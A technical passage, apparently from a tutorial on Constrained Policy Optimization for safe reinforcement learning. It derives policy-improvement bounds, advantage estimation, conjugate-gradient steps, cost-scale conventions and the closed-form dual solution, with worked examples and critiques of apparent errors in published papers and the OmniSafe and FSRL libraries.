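Later algorithms have made the same trade-off. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains policies to withstand disturbances, derives constraints with divergence penalties, then replaces those penalties with a separate limit on step size. It keeps other penalty terms for the worst disturbance, but notes that earlier work generally avoids the theoretical constants because they can weight the constraints too heavily.

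### Replacing the horizon with the speed of forgetting

Much of the looseness comes from the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), which allows a change in the robot's course to affect every later step. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) replace that factor with a measure of how long the effect of such a change lasts. They treat discounting as a random restart, in which the process continues with probability γ at each step and otherwise returns to its starting distribution. The discounted state distribution is then the long-run distribution of an ordinary Markov chain, and existing theory describes how such distributions respond to small changes in the chain.

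Their measure, the ergodicity coefficient, is

τ = max ‖ Σ γᵗ (P′)ᵗ x ‖₁, over all x with Σ x(s) = 0 and ‖x‖₁ = 1,

where P′ is the new policy's transition matrix. The vector x moves some probability from one set of states to another, and τ is the largest total displacement that can follow from it. Two robots in different places may soon behave alike, in which case the later terms vanish. In place of the earlier lemma, Dai and Gluzman obtain

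‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γτ · E[ D_TV(s) ], with s from d^π.

They also show that no smaller constant works for every old policy in an inequality of this form. Since τ is at most 1/(1 − γ), the new bound is never worse than CPO's. In the passage example from the previous section, τ is 1.18 while 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the penalty falls from 0.196 to 0.023. The actual error is 0.009.

The permitted excess cost becomes √(2δ) γ ε_C τ/(1 − γ). The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes only from summing the cost over time. If the limit applies to the cost per step, this factor disappears and the bound stays finite as γ approaches 1.

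The largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix is always 1, and the next largest in absolute value, λ₂, determines how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. With n states, τ is at most (n − 1)/(1 − γ|λ₂|). This bound is exact for two states and a positive λ₂, so λ₂ = 0.5 and γ = 0.995 give a τ of about 2 instead of 200, and CPO's factor of 5,630 drops to 56. The bound is useless for a walking robot with a continuous range of states, because n is infinite. τ itself may still be small, but it depends on the new policy and on unknown transition probabilities. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to infinitely many discrete states, such as queue lengths, and to decisions at irregular times.

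Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, drop discounting and use κ − 1 instead. Here κ is Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps the process needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution. This average is the same from every starting state. It is finite only if the robot can get from any state to any other, so a robot that falls over must be able to start again. They also built an average-reward version of TRPO. On a simulated humanoid, over runs of up to 1,000 steps, it scored 50% higher than ordinary TRPO with its best discount factor, 0.95. That value seems at odds with Dai and Gluzman's remark that TRPO works best with γ close to 1.

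Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, adapted CPO to limits on the average cost per step. For a policy that starts within its limit, their guarantee is

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) σ ε_C,

where J_C and d are now costs per step and σ is the largest value of 1/√(1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ other than 1. If the current policy is over its limit, they enlarge δ by an amount that grows with the square of the excess. On a task in which a four-legged robot gathers apples, ACPO earned 41% more reward per step than CPO while meeting the limit.

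However, the square root in σ is a mistake. Suppose a robot in a safe yard strays into a hazard with probability 0.005 per step. Inside the hazard, it can try an exit, which gets it out with probability 0.505, or wander, which gets it out with probability 0.005. Under the old policy, the robot tries the exit on 1% of its steps in the hazard and spends a third of its time there. Under the new policy, it never tries the exit and spends half its time in the hazard.

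The average total variation between the two policies is 0.0033. The slowest policy has λ₂ = 0.99, so σ is at most 10, and the lemma behind ACPO's guarantee limits the change in the share of time spent in the hazard to 0.033. The actual change is 0.167. The cost bound built on this lemma also fails, because it permits a surrogate error of at most 0.022 and the actual error is 0.056. Without the square root, the constant is 100, which equals both τ and κ − 1 here, and the bounds hold. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* presents σ as a tighter constant than Kemeny's, but this example invalidates that comparison.

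Even the sharper bounds become too loose over long horizons. Li and colleagues calculate a classical penalty of 1,677 for a language-model response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 10⁻⁴ at each token. Their own bounds reduce the penalty to 8.2, or to 4.1 with further information about total variation. Both values exceed the maximum reward of 1 in this setting, although Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous. The divergences would have to be about ten times smaller to bring the 8.2 penalty below 1.

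### Whether the guarantee is only nominal

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, object that the accuracy of bounds like CPO's depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and that these methods never formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that TRPO's theory favours the smallest step, but the algorithm attempts the largest one permitted because a linear objective always has its best point on the boundary of the trust region. CPO's guarantee also ignores errors in the estimated advantages and costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's bound and acknowledges that its version has the same omission and the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

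This criticism is fair when the guarantee is read as a bound on how much cost a robot will incur. CPO kept costs near the limit in its original experiments, but the guarantee could have allowed any cost at those settings, so it cannot explain the result.

The bound can still be defended as a guide to what a designer should keep small, namely the radius δ, the cost advantages in the worst state, and how long a change in course persists. Zhang and Ross use it in this way. They admit that nobody can calculate the best δ for a large problem, but suggest a larger δ where the influence of earlier states fades quickly and a smaller one where it fades slowly. This advice is sensible, and a designer who knows the task can follow it without knowing ε.

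The bound understates how much a smaller trust region helps. With ε_C held fixed, halving δ reduces the permitted excess by 29%, whereas the actual error of a small step roughly halves. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) proves a bound that is proportional to δ. If L limits the curvature of the cost return and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, the error of the linear prediction is at most (L/2)‖x‖². The trust region ensures that ‖x‖² ≤ 2δ/μ, so the error is at most Lδ/μ.

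However, L is unknown for a neural network, and μ can be tiny. In the one-parameter policy from the introduction, μ falls from 0.25 to about 0.0025 as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, which makes the bound a hundred times weaker for the same L. PROSH has a similar problem. Its limit on cost during training depends only on the accuracy of a learned critic, but that accuracy is defined by the largest error over all states and actions, which cannot be determined from a batch of runs.

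## Estimating the quantities the update needs from one batch

Before each update, CPO uses a batch of runs from the current policy π_k to estimate the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b, the excess cost c and the effect of the Fisher matrix H.

The surrogate needs states from π_k and actions from the new policy, while the batch has both from π_k. Weighting each recorded action by π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) corrects for this, so an action that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. At the current parameters every weight is 1, and its derivative is ∇log π(a|s). With N time steps and M episodes in the batch, the estimates are

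g = (1/N) Σ Â ∇log π(a|s),
b = 1/(1 − γ) · (1/N) Σ Â_C ∇log π(a|s),
c = (1/M) Σ (discounted cost of each episode) − d,

where Â and Â_C are estimates of the advantage and cost advantage at each step. Multiplying g by a constant doesn't change which step is best, so a program can leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ) there. It can't do so for b, because the constraint adds b·x to c.

### Estimating advantages with a critic

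An advantage compares an action with the policy's average behaviour in the same state, but a run shows only what followed the action the robot took. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe a "vine" method that returns to a recorded state and tries several actions from there. The resulting estimates are much less noisy, but usually only a simulator can restore a state. The common alternative is a critic, a neural network V that predicts the return from each state. CPO trains a second critic, V_C, for cost.

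The critic turns each time step into a small estimate of the advantage,

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

(This δ_t is unrelated to the trust-region radius δ.) If V were exact, δ_t would be correct on average. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on walking robots, adds up the later terms with decreasing weights:

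Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the first term remains and the estimate depends heavily on the critic. With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the discounted rewards the robot collected minus V(s_t). This estimate adds no bias to the gradient, however poor the critic is, but it includes the randomness of everything that happened afterwards.

The two-decision process from earlier shows the trade-off. The true cost advantage of entering the passage is 0.081. Suppose the cost critic predicts 0.3 in the passage, where the true value is 0.1, but is correct at the start. The estimate then depends on λ and on whether the robot goes on to take the shortcut, which it does 10% of the time:

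| λ | Estimate if it takes the free route | Estimate if it takes the shortcut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.576 | 0.171 |
| 1 | −0.009 | 0.891 | 0.081 |

Raising λ removes the critic's error from the average but spreads the individual estimates further apart.

In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, intermediate values of λ worked best, between 0.96 and 0.99 for a two-legged robot. They found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitive. Their theory treats terms beyond about 1/(1 − γλ) steps as negligible. At γ = 0.995, the estimate therefore covers about 200 steps with λ = 1, 18 with λ = 0.95 and 2 with λ = 0.5, and it relies on the critic for anything later.

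The critic learns by regression to predict the discounted sum of rewards after each recorded state. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages and update the policy before they refit the critic, because a critic that had already fitted the new batch perfectly could make every δ_t zero, and the gradient would vanish.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* extends the surrogates and their bounds to GAE.

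### The λ for cost

Achiam and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for reward in all their experiments, but found that a separate value worked best for cost. The simple point robots learned equally well with all three values tried for cost, 0.5, 0.92 and 1. The four-legged "ant" and the humanoid needed a value below 1, because with λ = 1 the algorithm substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. The researchers chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

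Noise probably explains the overestimate. Random errors across thousands of parameters rarely cancel, so they lengthen the estimated gradient. If the error is twice as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, the estimate is about 2.2 times as long as the true gradient. If H is the identity matrix, a step directly opposite this estimate would appear to reduce cost five times as much as it does.

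| Task | Steps per batch | Steps per episode | Full episodes per batch | Cost limit | Cost λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 3,300 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |

Achiam and colleagues linked the need for a lower λ to the larger robots' higher-dimensional environments. But those robots also had much longer episodes, as the table shows. A point robot's episode lasts at most 65 steps, so little noise accumulates even with λ = 1. Episode length may therefore matter as much as the robot's complexity.

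The cost function may also partly explain the value 0.5. The cost in the two Circle tasks that used it included a learned prediction of whether the robot would enter the unsafe area within 20 steps, so an estimate covering two steps still gave some warning. A value of 0.92 seems the safer first choice for a plain cost of 0 or 1, because it covers about 12 steps and relies less on the critic.

### Conjugate gradients

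Solving the update involves H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. The humanoid's policy network has about 9,000 parameters, so its H has about 81 million entries. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the weights between those layers alone would give H more than 4 billion entries. CPO therefore, like TRPO, never forms H.

The conjugate gradient method needs only the product Hv for a given vector v, where H is the second derivative of the average KL divergence with respect to θ at the current policy. To compute Hv, the program differentiates the divergence with respect to θ, takes the dot product of the result with v, and differentiates again. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, can save further time by using only a subset of the batch's states for this calculation.

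The conjugate gradient method then solves Hx = g from such products. It starts with x = 0, a remaining error r = g and a search direction p = g, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute z = Hp.
2. Add αp to x, where α = (r·r)/(p·z) is the best distance to move along p.
3. Subtract αz from r.
4. Set the next direction to the new r plus βp, where β is the new r·r divided by the old one.

The last operation keeps progress along one direction from undoing progress along another. With exact arithmetic, the method reaches the solution in at most as many iterations as there are parameters, but in practice it stops much sooner. FSRL, another library with a version of CPO, allows ten iterations and stops earlier if r·r falls below 10⁻⁸. A second run with b in place of g gives H⁻¹b.

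Stopping early mainly affects directions in which the policy's behaviour barely changes. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and g = (1, 1). The exact solution of Hx = g is (1, 100), because the second parameter can move a long way while adding little divergence. After one iteration the method reaches only (1.98, 1.98), which still points along the ordinary gradient. However, x·g equals xᵀHx after every iteration, so TRPO's scaling formula still takes the step exactly to the edge of the approximate trust region, though in a less efficient direction.

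Damping replaces H with H + ζI, where ζ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This keeps the problem solvable when the curvature estimated from the batch is zero in some direction. FSRL uses ζ = 0.1 by default, which changes the answer in the example to (0.91, 9.1).

Damping also shortens the step if the same damped matrix sets its length. For the one-parameter policy in the introduction, H is about 0.0025 at θ = 6, so a ζ of 0.1 is 40 times larger and reduces the longest permitted step from 2.8 to 0.44. The shorter step slows progress, but when taken back towards even odds, its true divergence is only about 0.0003, well within the radius that the full step exceeded.

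OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* lists this approximate inversion among CPO's sources of error, along with sampling and the linear and quadratic approximations. *KFCPO* (2025) replaces it with K-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of H by a product of two small matrices that take little computation to invert. On the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, KFCPO's average return was 10% to 50% higher than that of the best competing method within the cost limit. KFCPO also changes how the reward and cost gradients are combined near the limit, so K-FAC may not account for all of the improvement.

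### Discounted and undiscounted limits

Designers often state a safety requirement as a total per episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, set a limit of 25 without discounting for episodes of 1,000 steps. A robot at that limit incurs an average cost of 0.025 per step. If the cost is spread evenly and γ = 0.995, its discounted cost return is

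0.025 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.995) ≈ 5.

Entering 25 as the limit in a program that measures discounted cost would therefore allow five times as much cost as intended.

No single factor converts total cost to discounted cost for every policy. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step in the first half of the episode and nothing in the second also has a total cost of 25, but its discounted cost is 9.2. If it incurs the same cost in the second half instead, its discounted cost is 0.75. Schulman and colleagues treat γ as a way to reduce noise in a problem whose real objective is undiscounted. With a cost limit, the choice of γ can also change which policies count as safe.

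Whichever scale a designer chooses, c, b and d must all use it. For a robot with a steady cost of 0.022 per step and a limit of 0.025, the choices are:

| Scale | Limit d | Excess c | Factor on the average cost gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | 25 | −3 | 1,000 |
| Discounted total | 5 | −0.6 | 200 |
| Cost per step | 0.025 | −0.003 | 1 |

With the discounted scale, each state should also be weighted by γᵗ, because the theory assumes that states are drawn from d^π. The second half of a 1,000-step episode gets 50% of the episode's weight in a plain batch average, but only 7.5% with discounting. The plain average suits the other two scales, although strictly they also need undiscounted advantages.

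OmniSafe's implementation of CPO puts c and b on different scales. It computes c as the average cost of an episode minus the limit, but takes b from the average cost advantage per step, without multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) or the episode length. Suppose the trust region permits changes of up to 0.005 in the average cost per step, or 5 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the limit is 25 and the episode cost is 22, the constraint should rule out part of the trust region. The code instead compares 0.005 with the remaining 3, treats the whole region as safe and proposes an ordinary TRPO step, which could raise the cost to 27. At 27, a step could remove the excess of 2 and perhaps still improve the reward, but the code treats the limit as out of reach and proposes a step aimed only at lowering cost. The code takes both reward and cost into account only when the episode cost is within 0.005 of the limit.

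By default, FSRL subtracts the mean from the cost advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not bias the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless for reward, but it puts b in different units from c, and the mismatch changes from batch to batch.

Agnihotri and colleagues report that setting γ = 1 in CPO to avoid the conversion performs poorly when the limit is on the long-run average cost, and that the usual procedure for estimating advantages no longer applies. CPO's theory assumes an infinite horizon with discounting, so *e-COP* (2024) presents a separate algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

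### Starting values

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, a radius of 0.01, and policy networks and critics with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 tanh units. FSRL has the same default radius, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 for both reward and cost. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of eight algorithms, used two hidden layers of 64 units for every method, while Ray and colleagues used two layers of 256. A reasonable first attempt would be a radius of δ = 0.01, two hidden layers of 64 units, a reward λ of 0.95, a cost λ of 0.92, ten conjugate gradient iterations and damping of 0.1.

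Batch size depends more on the task. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per update for their simpler robots and 60,000 for a four-legged one. At 1,000 steps per episode, 30,000 steps supply only 30 episode costs from which to estimate c. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 25, their average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.6, which is almost a fifth of the limit. Halving that error would take 120,000 steps per update. A robot that acts 100 times a second, like those in the GAE experiments, would need 20 minutes to collect them.

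## Solving the linearized step through its dual

Once CPO has estimated g, b and c and can multiply vectors by H, it still has to choose the parameter change x. For a policy network, x has thousands of entries. CPO avoids searching over all of them by solving a second problem, the dual, which has one unknown for each constraint. With one cost there are two, λ and ν, and they act as prices on the trust region and the cost limit. (This λ is unrelated to the λ of advantage estimation.)

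### The linear-quadratic problem

Close to the current policy, the surrogate gain is roughly g·x, the predicted excess cost is roughly c + b·x, and the divergence is roughly ½xᵀHx. With m costs, each with its own gradient b_i and excess c_i, the problem from the introduction becomes

maximize g·x
subject to c_i + b_i·x ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m
and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The trust region is an ellipsoid centred on the current policy, and each cost limit restricts the step to one side of a hyperplane. The best step is the point furthest in the direction of g that lies inside the ellipsoid and satisfies every cost limit. Damping makes H positive definite, so the problem is convex and every local optimum is global.

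### The dual

With a single cost, put a price ν ≥ 0 on each unit of predicted cost above the limit, and a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of divergence above δ:

L(x, λ, ν) = g·x − ν(c + b·x) − λ(½xᵀHx − δ).

If x satisfies both constraints, neither bracket is positive, so L is at least g·x. The maximum of L over all x is therefore an upper bound on the gain of any allowed step. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound. If some step strictly satisfies both constraints, the minimum bound equals the best gain, by Slater's theorem.

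For fixed prices with λ > 0, the maximum over x is easy to find. Setting the derivative g − νb − λHx to zero gives

x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ.

Three numbers summarize everything the dual needs to know about the gradients:

q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b, s = bᵀH⁻¹b.

Putting x back into L leaves a function of the prices alone, to be minimized:

D(λ, ν) = (q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ.

For m costs, let B be the matrix with columns b_1 to b_m. Then ν and c become vectors with m entries, r becomes the vector BᵀH⁻¹g, and the matrix S = BᵀH⁻¹B replaces s:

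D(λ, ν) = (q − 2r·ν + νᵀSν)/(2λ) − c·ν + λδ,
x = H⁻¹(g − Bν)/λ.

The dual has m + 1 unknowns however large the network is, because x has been eliminated and each constraint contributes one Lagrange multiplier. For the humanoid robot in the CPO experiments, this reduces about 9,000 unknowns to two. So few are enough because the best step is always a linear combination of H⁻¹g and the vectors H⁻¹b_i, which have already been computed by conjugate gradients. The multipliers only set the proportions of the combination and the length of the step.

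By the same formula, CPO's step is the one TRPO would take if the objective were reward minus ν times cost, so each update amounts to a penalty method with a newly chosen weight. When Achiam and colleagues used a fixed penalty instead to train a four-legged robot to run in a circle, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

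### The closed form for one cost

With one cost, the dual can be solved by hand. For a given λ, the derivative of D with respect to ν is zero at (r + λc)/s. A price cannot be negative, so

ν = max(0, (r + λc)/s).

If ν is positive, substituting it into D gives

D = G/(2λ) + λW/2 − rc/s, where G = q − r²/s and W = 2δ − c²/s.

This expression is smallest at λ = √(G/W), and the best gain is √(GW) − rc/s. G is what remains of q after removing the part of the reward gradient that the cost limit blocks, and it is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. W is what remains of the trust region after moving to the cost boundary by the shortest route.

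If ν is zero, then D = q/(2λ) + λδ, the minimum is at λ = √(q/(2δ)), and x is the ordinary TRPO step.

Comparing c²/s with 2δ shows whether the cost boundary, c + b·x = 0, passes through the trust region. The boundary point with the smallest divergence is x = −(c/s)H⁻¹b, where xᵀHx = c²/s. The trust region allows xᵀHx up to 2δ, so if c²/s is larger, the whole region lies on one side of the boundary, and the sign of c determines which side. Equivalently, the test compares |c|, the distance to the limit, with √(2δs), the most that any step in the trust region can change the predicted cost.

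| Case | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit irrelevant | c < 0 and c²/s ≥ 2δ | TRPO step, ν = 0 |
| Limit inactive at the optimum | c²/s < 2δ and c + r√(2δ/q) ≤ 0 | TRPO step, ν = 0 |
| Limit active | c²/s < 2δ and c + r√(2δ/q) > 0 | λ = √(G/W), ν = (r + λc)/s |
| No feasible step | c > 0 and c²/s ≥ 2δ | recovery step that only lowers cost |

The quantity c + r√(2δ/q) is the predicted excess after a TRPO step. If the TRPO step stays within the limit, it is the best step, since no step in the trust region has a higher predicted gain. If it exceeds the limit, ν cannot be zero, so the formulas for a positive ν apply.

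Achiam and colleagues use a longer procedure. They find the best λ for each of two cases, one where ν is positive and one where it is zero. If either λ falls outside the range where its case applies, they move it to the nearest end of that range. They then keep whichever λ has the better dual value. Checking the TRPO step directly gives the same answer and leaves fewer places for a sign error.

### A worked example

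In a two-parameter example, H is the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.5. The trust region is the disc of radius 1, and only the first parameter affects cost. These values give q = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, so G = 1 and W = 1 − c².

Suppose the current policy is 0.6 under its limit, so c = −0.6. The TRPO step is (0.71, 0.71), and its predicted cost is 0.11 over the limit. The limit is therefore active, and

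λ = √(1/0.64) = 1.25,
ν = 1 − 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.25,
x = ((1, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 0))/1.25 = (0.6, 0.8).

This step lies on the edge of the disc and uses all of the remaining allowance of 0.6. Its predicted gain of 1.4 equals the dual value √0.64 + 0.6, so no better step exists.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points:

| c | c²/s (2δ = 1) | λ | ν | x | Predicted gain | Predicted excess cost |
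|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | −0.49 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 1.41 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | −0.19 |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.25 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 1.75 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 2.33 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | – | – | none | – | – |

At c = −0.9 the boundary cuts through the disc, but the best step stops short of it, so the limit is inactive. At c = 1.2 even the step (−1, 0), which lowers cost the most, leaves the policy 0.2 over the limit. In between, a policy that is over its limit can return to it in one step. That step may still increase reward, as at c = 0.6, or it may have to reduce it, as at c = 0.8.

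The dual variable ν is the rate at which the best predicted gain increases with the cost limit, and λ is the rate at which it increases with δ. Raising the cost limit by 0.01 adds about 0.0025 to the gain at c = −0.6 and seven times as much at c = 0.6.

### Two conventions in the CPO paper

The main text of the CPO paper states the problem as above, as a maximization with ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The closed form in its appendix is instead for minimizing g·x subject to xᵀHx ≤ δ. Applying it to the main-text problem requires replacing g with −g and δ with 2δ. The last term of the dual in the main text is λδ/2, which matches the appendix's constraint, but the stated problem requires λδ. OmniSafe's documentation reprints the problem alongside the mismatched dual.

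Changing the sign of g but forgetting to double δ is an easy mistake to miss. In the example with c = −0.6, the appendix formula then gives λ = √(2/0.5) = 2 and x = (0.5, 0.5). The predicted cost is 0.1 under the limit, so the limit looks inactive. But the step uses only half the permitted divergence, and its predicted gain is 1 instead of 1.4.

The mistake has the same effect as halving the trust-region radius. Steps are shorter by a factor of √2 but stay within the predicted limit, so there is no visible failure. But when a policy is over its limit, the program can wrongly report that no step is feasible. At c = 0.8, it compares 0.64 with 0.5 instead of 1 and misses the feasible step (−0.8, 0.6). The paper's formula for the recovery step does use 2δ, so a program that copied every printed formula would take ordinary steps at half the radius and recovery steps at the full radius.

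The OmniSafe and FSRL libraries both use 2δ throughout. OmniSafe also makes a sign error. It computes r from the gradient that increases reward, but keeps the appendix's formula ν = (λc − r)/s, which is correct only for a minimization. With c = −0.6, the code gets ν = 0 and proposes the TRPO step, which breaks the limit. A check then shortens the step to (0.57, 0.57), for a gain of 1.13. With c = 0.6, the code proposes the same TRPO step, which would raise cost further. The check rejects it at every length, so the policy does not move. The error probably has little effect in practice, because OmniSafe's mismatched cost units mean it rarely reaches this part of the code.

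FSRL reverses the sign of the cost gradient as well, which makes the appendix's formula correct. But it then rescales every step to length 1 in parameter space, which discards the length set by λ, so the later check has to determine a suitable length. This makes no difference in the example with c = −0.6, because the step (0.6, 0.8) already has length 1.

A quick test of any implementation is to run the example with c = −0.6, which should return (0.6, 0.8) before any check on the step.

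### When reward and cost pull almost the same way

The closed form becomes unreliable when g and b are nearly parallel, because G is then a small difference between two much larger numbers. This might happen for a robot that can earn more reward only by running through the hazard. Changing g in the example to (1, 0.01) gives q = 1.0001 and G = 0.0001, and the best step for c = −0.6 is still (0.6, 0.8). But an error of +0.001 in q changes the step to (0.6, 0.24), and an error of −0.001 makes G negative, so it has no real square root. Stopping conjugate gradients early can easily cause errors of that size. FSRL skips the update if λ is NaN, which a comment in its code attributes to occasional negative estimates of q.

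Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, call the exact solution numerically fragile when H is large or ill-conditioned. Their algorithm blends the TRPO step for reward with the step that lowers cost fastest, both of which are easy to compute. The blended step always stays inside the trust region but may stop well short of its boundary. To lower cost by 0.6 in the original example, the algorithm puts 77% of the weight on the cost step, which gives (−0.6, 0.17). This lowers the predicted return by 0.43, whereas the exact step (−0.6, 0.8) raises it by 0.2.

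Wagner and colleagues also derive the exact solution as a quadratic equation for ν, which they say has a unique positive root. For c = 0.6, however, the equation is 0.64ν² − 1.28ν + 0.28 = 0, which has two positive roots, 0.25 and 1.75. The derivation squares both sides of an equation, which loses the sign of c, so 0.25 is actually the solution for c = −0.6. Using it for c = 0.6 would raise cost by 0.6 instead of lowering it. When c is positive, the larger root is correct. Their algorithm does not use this formula, so the error does not affect their experiments.

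PCPO, one of the algorithms in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need multipliers either. It takes the full TRPO step and then moves to the nearest point on the cost boundary. For c = −0.6 this gives (0.6, 0.71), with a gain of 1.31. For c = 1.2 it gives (−1.2, 0.71), which meets the predicted limit but has a divergence of 0.97, almost twice the radius.

A more drastic simplification is to replace H with the identity matrix for every problem, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) does in its CGPO algorithm. The trust region becomes a ball in parameter space, q, r and s become ordinary dot products, and the cases stay the same. However, a ball limits the change in the parameters, which is a poor measure of the change in behaviour.

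### Several costs

Each additional cost constraint requires another run of conjugate gradients to obtain H⁻¹b_i and adds one unknown to the dual. Achiam and colleagues had only one cost constraint in each experiment and used the closed form. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) handles robots with several limits, such as on collisions, energy use and falls, by passing the dual to a general convex solver. With only a handful of unknowns, solving the dual takes little time compared with collecting the batch.

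The closed form does extend to any set of limits that are known to be active. Keeping only those costs in r, S and c,

λ = √( (q − rᵀS⁻¹r)/(2δ − cᵀS⁻¹c) ), ν = S⁻¹(r + λc).

It is hard to know which limits are active, because enforcing one can push the step over another. Take three parameters, with H the identity, g = (1, 1, 1) and δ = 0.5. One cost depends on the first parameter and limits its change to 0.48, and another depends on the second parameter and limits its change to 0.6. The TRPO step is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which breaks only the limit of 0.48. Enforcing that limit alone gives (0.48, 0.62, 0.62), which breaks the other one. With both active, the solution is (0.48, 0.6, 0.64), with λ = 1.5625 and multipliers of 0.25 and 0.0625 on the two cost limits. A program can try every combination of active limits for two or three costs, but m costs have 2^m combinations, so a convex solver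 is better when there are more.

Passing the test c_i²/s_i < 2δ for each cost separately does not guarantee a feasible step. If one cost requires the first parameter to fall by 0.5 and another requires it to rise by 0.5, a step in the unit disc can meet either limit but not both. In this case, the dual function D decreases without bound as the multipliers grow.

### Prices solved afresh and prices carried over

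Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that takes almost the same step. Both move along H⁻¹(g − νb) to the edge of the trust region, but they set ν differently. CPO solves for ν in every update, while the Lagrangian method adds α times the current excess cost to the previous ν.

Suppose that g and b in the two-parameter example never change and the predictions are exact. Starting from c = −0.6, CPO reaches the limit in one step. It then sets ν = 1 and moves along the boundary by (0, 1) in each update. The Lagrangian method starts with ν = 0 and does not raise it until the policy has exceeded the limit. With α = 0.01, the better of the two rates that Achiam and colleagues tried, ν takes 20 updates to pass 1, and by then the cost is 9.7 over its limit. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so it ends up much too high.

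The multiplier lagged in a similar way in the CPO experiments with simulated robots. Under the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. The correct multiplier jumped, the carried-over multiplier could not keep up, and cost spiked. Starting with a high multiplier is not a good remedy. With an initial ν of 1,000, the simple point robots met their limits but could lose much of their return. Wagner and colleagues point out a further problem with a limit of zero, which is that cost can never be below the limit, so a carried-over multiplier can only rise.

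Constraint multipliers from CPO and a Lagrangian method are comparable only if they are in the same units. If a program omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from g, its λ and ν are both too small by that factor, which is 200 at γ = 0.995.

Solving afresh also has a disadvantage, because all the noise in one batch goes directly into the multiplier ν. If the true c is −0.6 but the batch estimate is −0.9, CPO sets ν to 0 and exceeds the limit. If the estimate is −0.3, it sets ν to 0.69 and gives up reward unnecessarily. A multiplier carried over between updates averages such errors over many batches, which may be part of the reason Lagrangian methods performed well against CPO on later benchmarks.

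The closed form suggests a compromise. When the limit is active, CPO's price is the sum of two parts,

ν = r/s + λc/s.

The term r/s is the multiplier at which a step leaves predicted cost unchanged, and λc/s is a correction that brings the policy back to its limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) carries over a slowly learned multiplier and adds a correction of αc/‖b‖² whenever the policy is over its limit, where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. If H is the identity, then s = ‖b‖², and the correction has the same form as CPO's, with α in place of λ. CSPO needs only first-order gradients, so it does not have to invert H. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, it returned to its limits faster than other Lagrangian and penalty methods and earned more reward within them.

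## Checking the step, and recovering when the policy is over its limit

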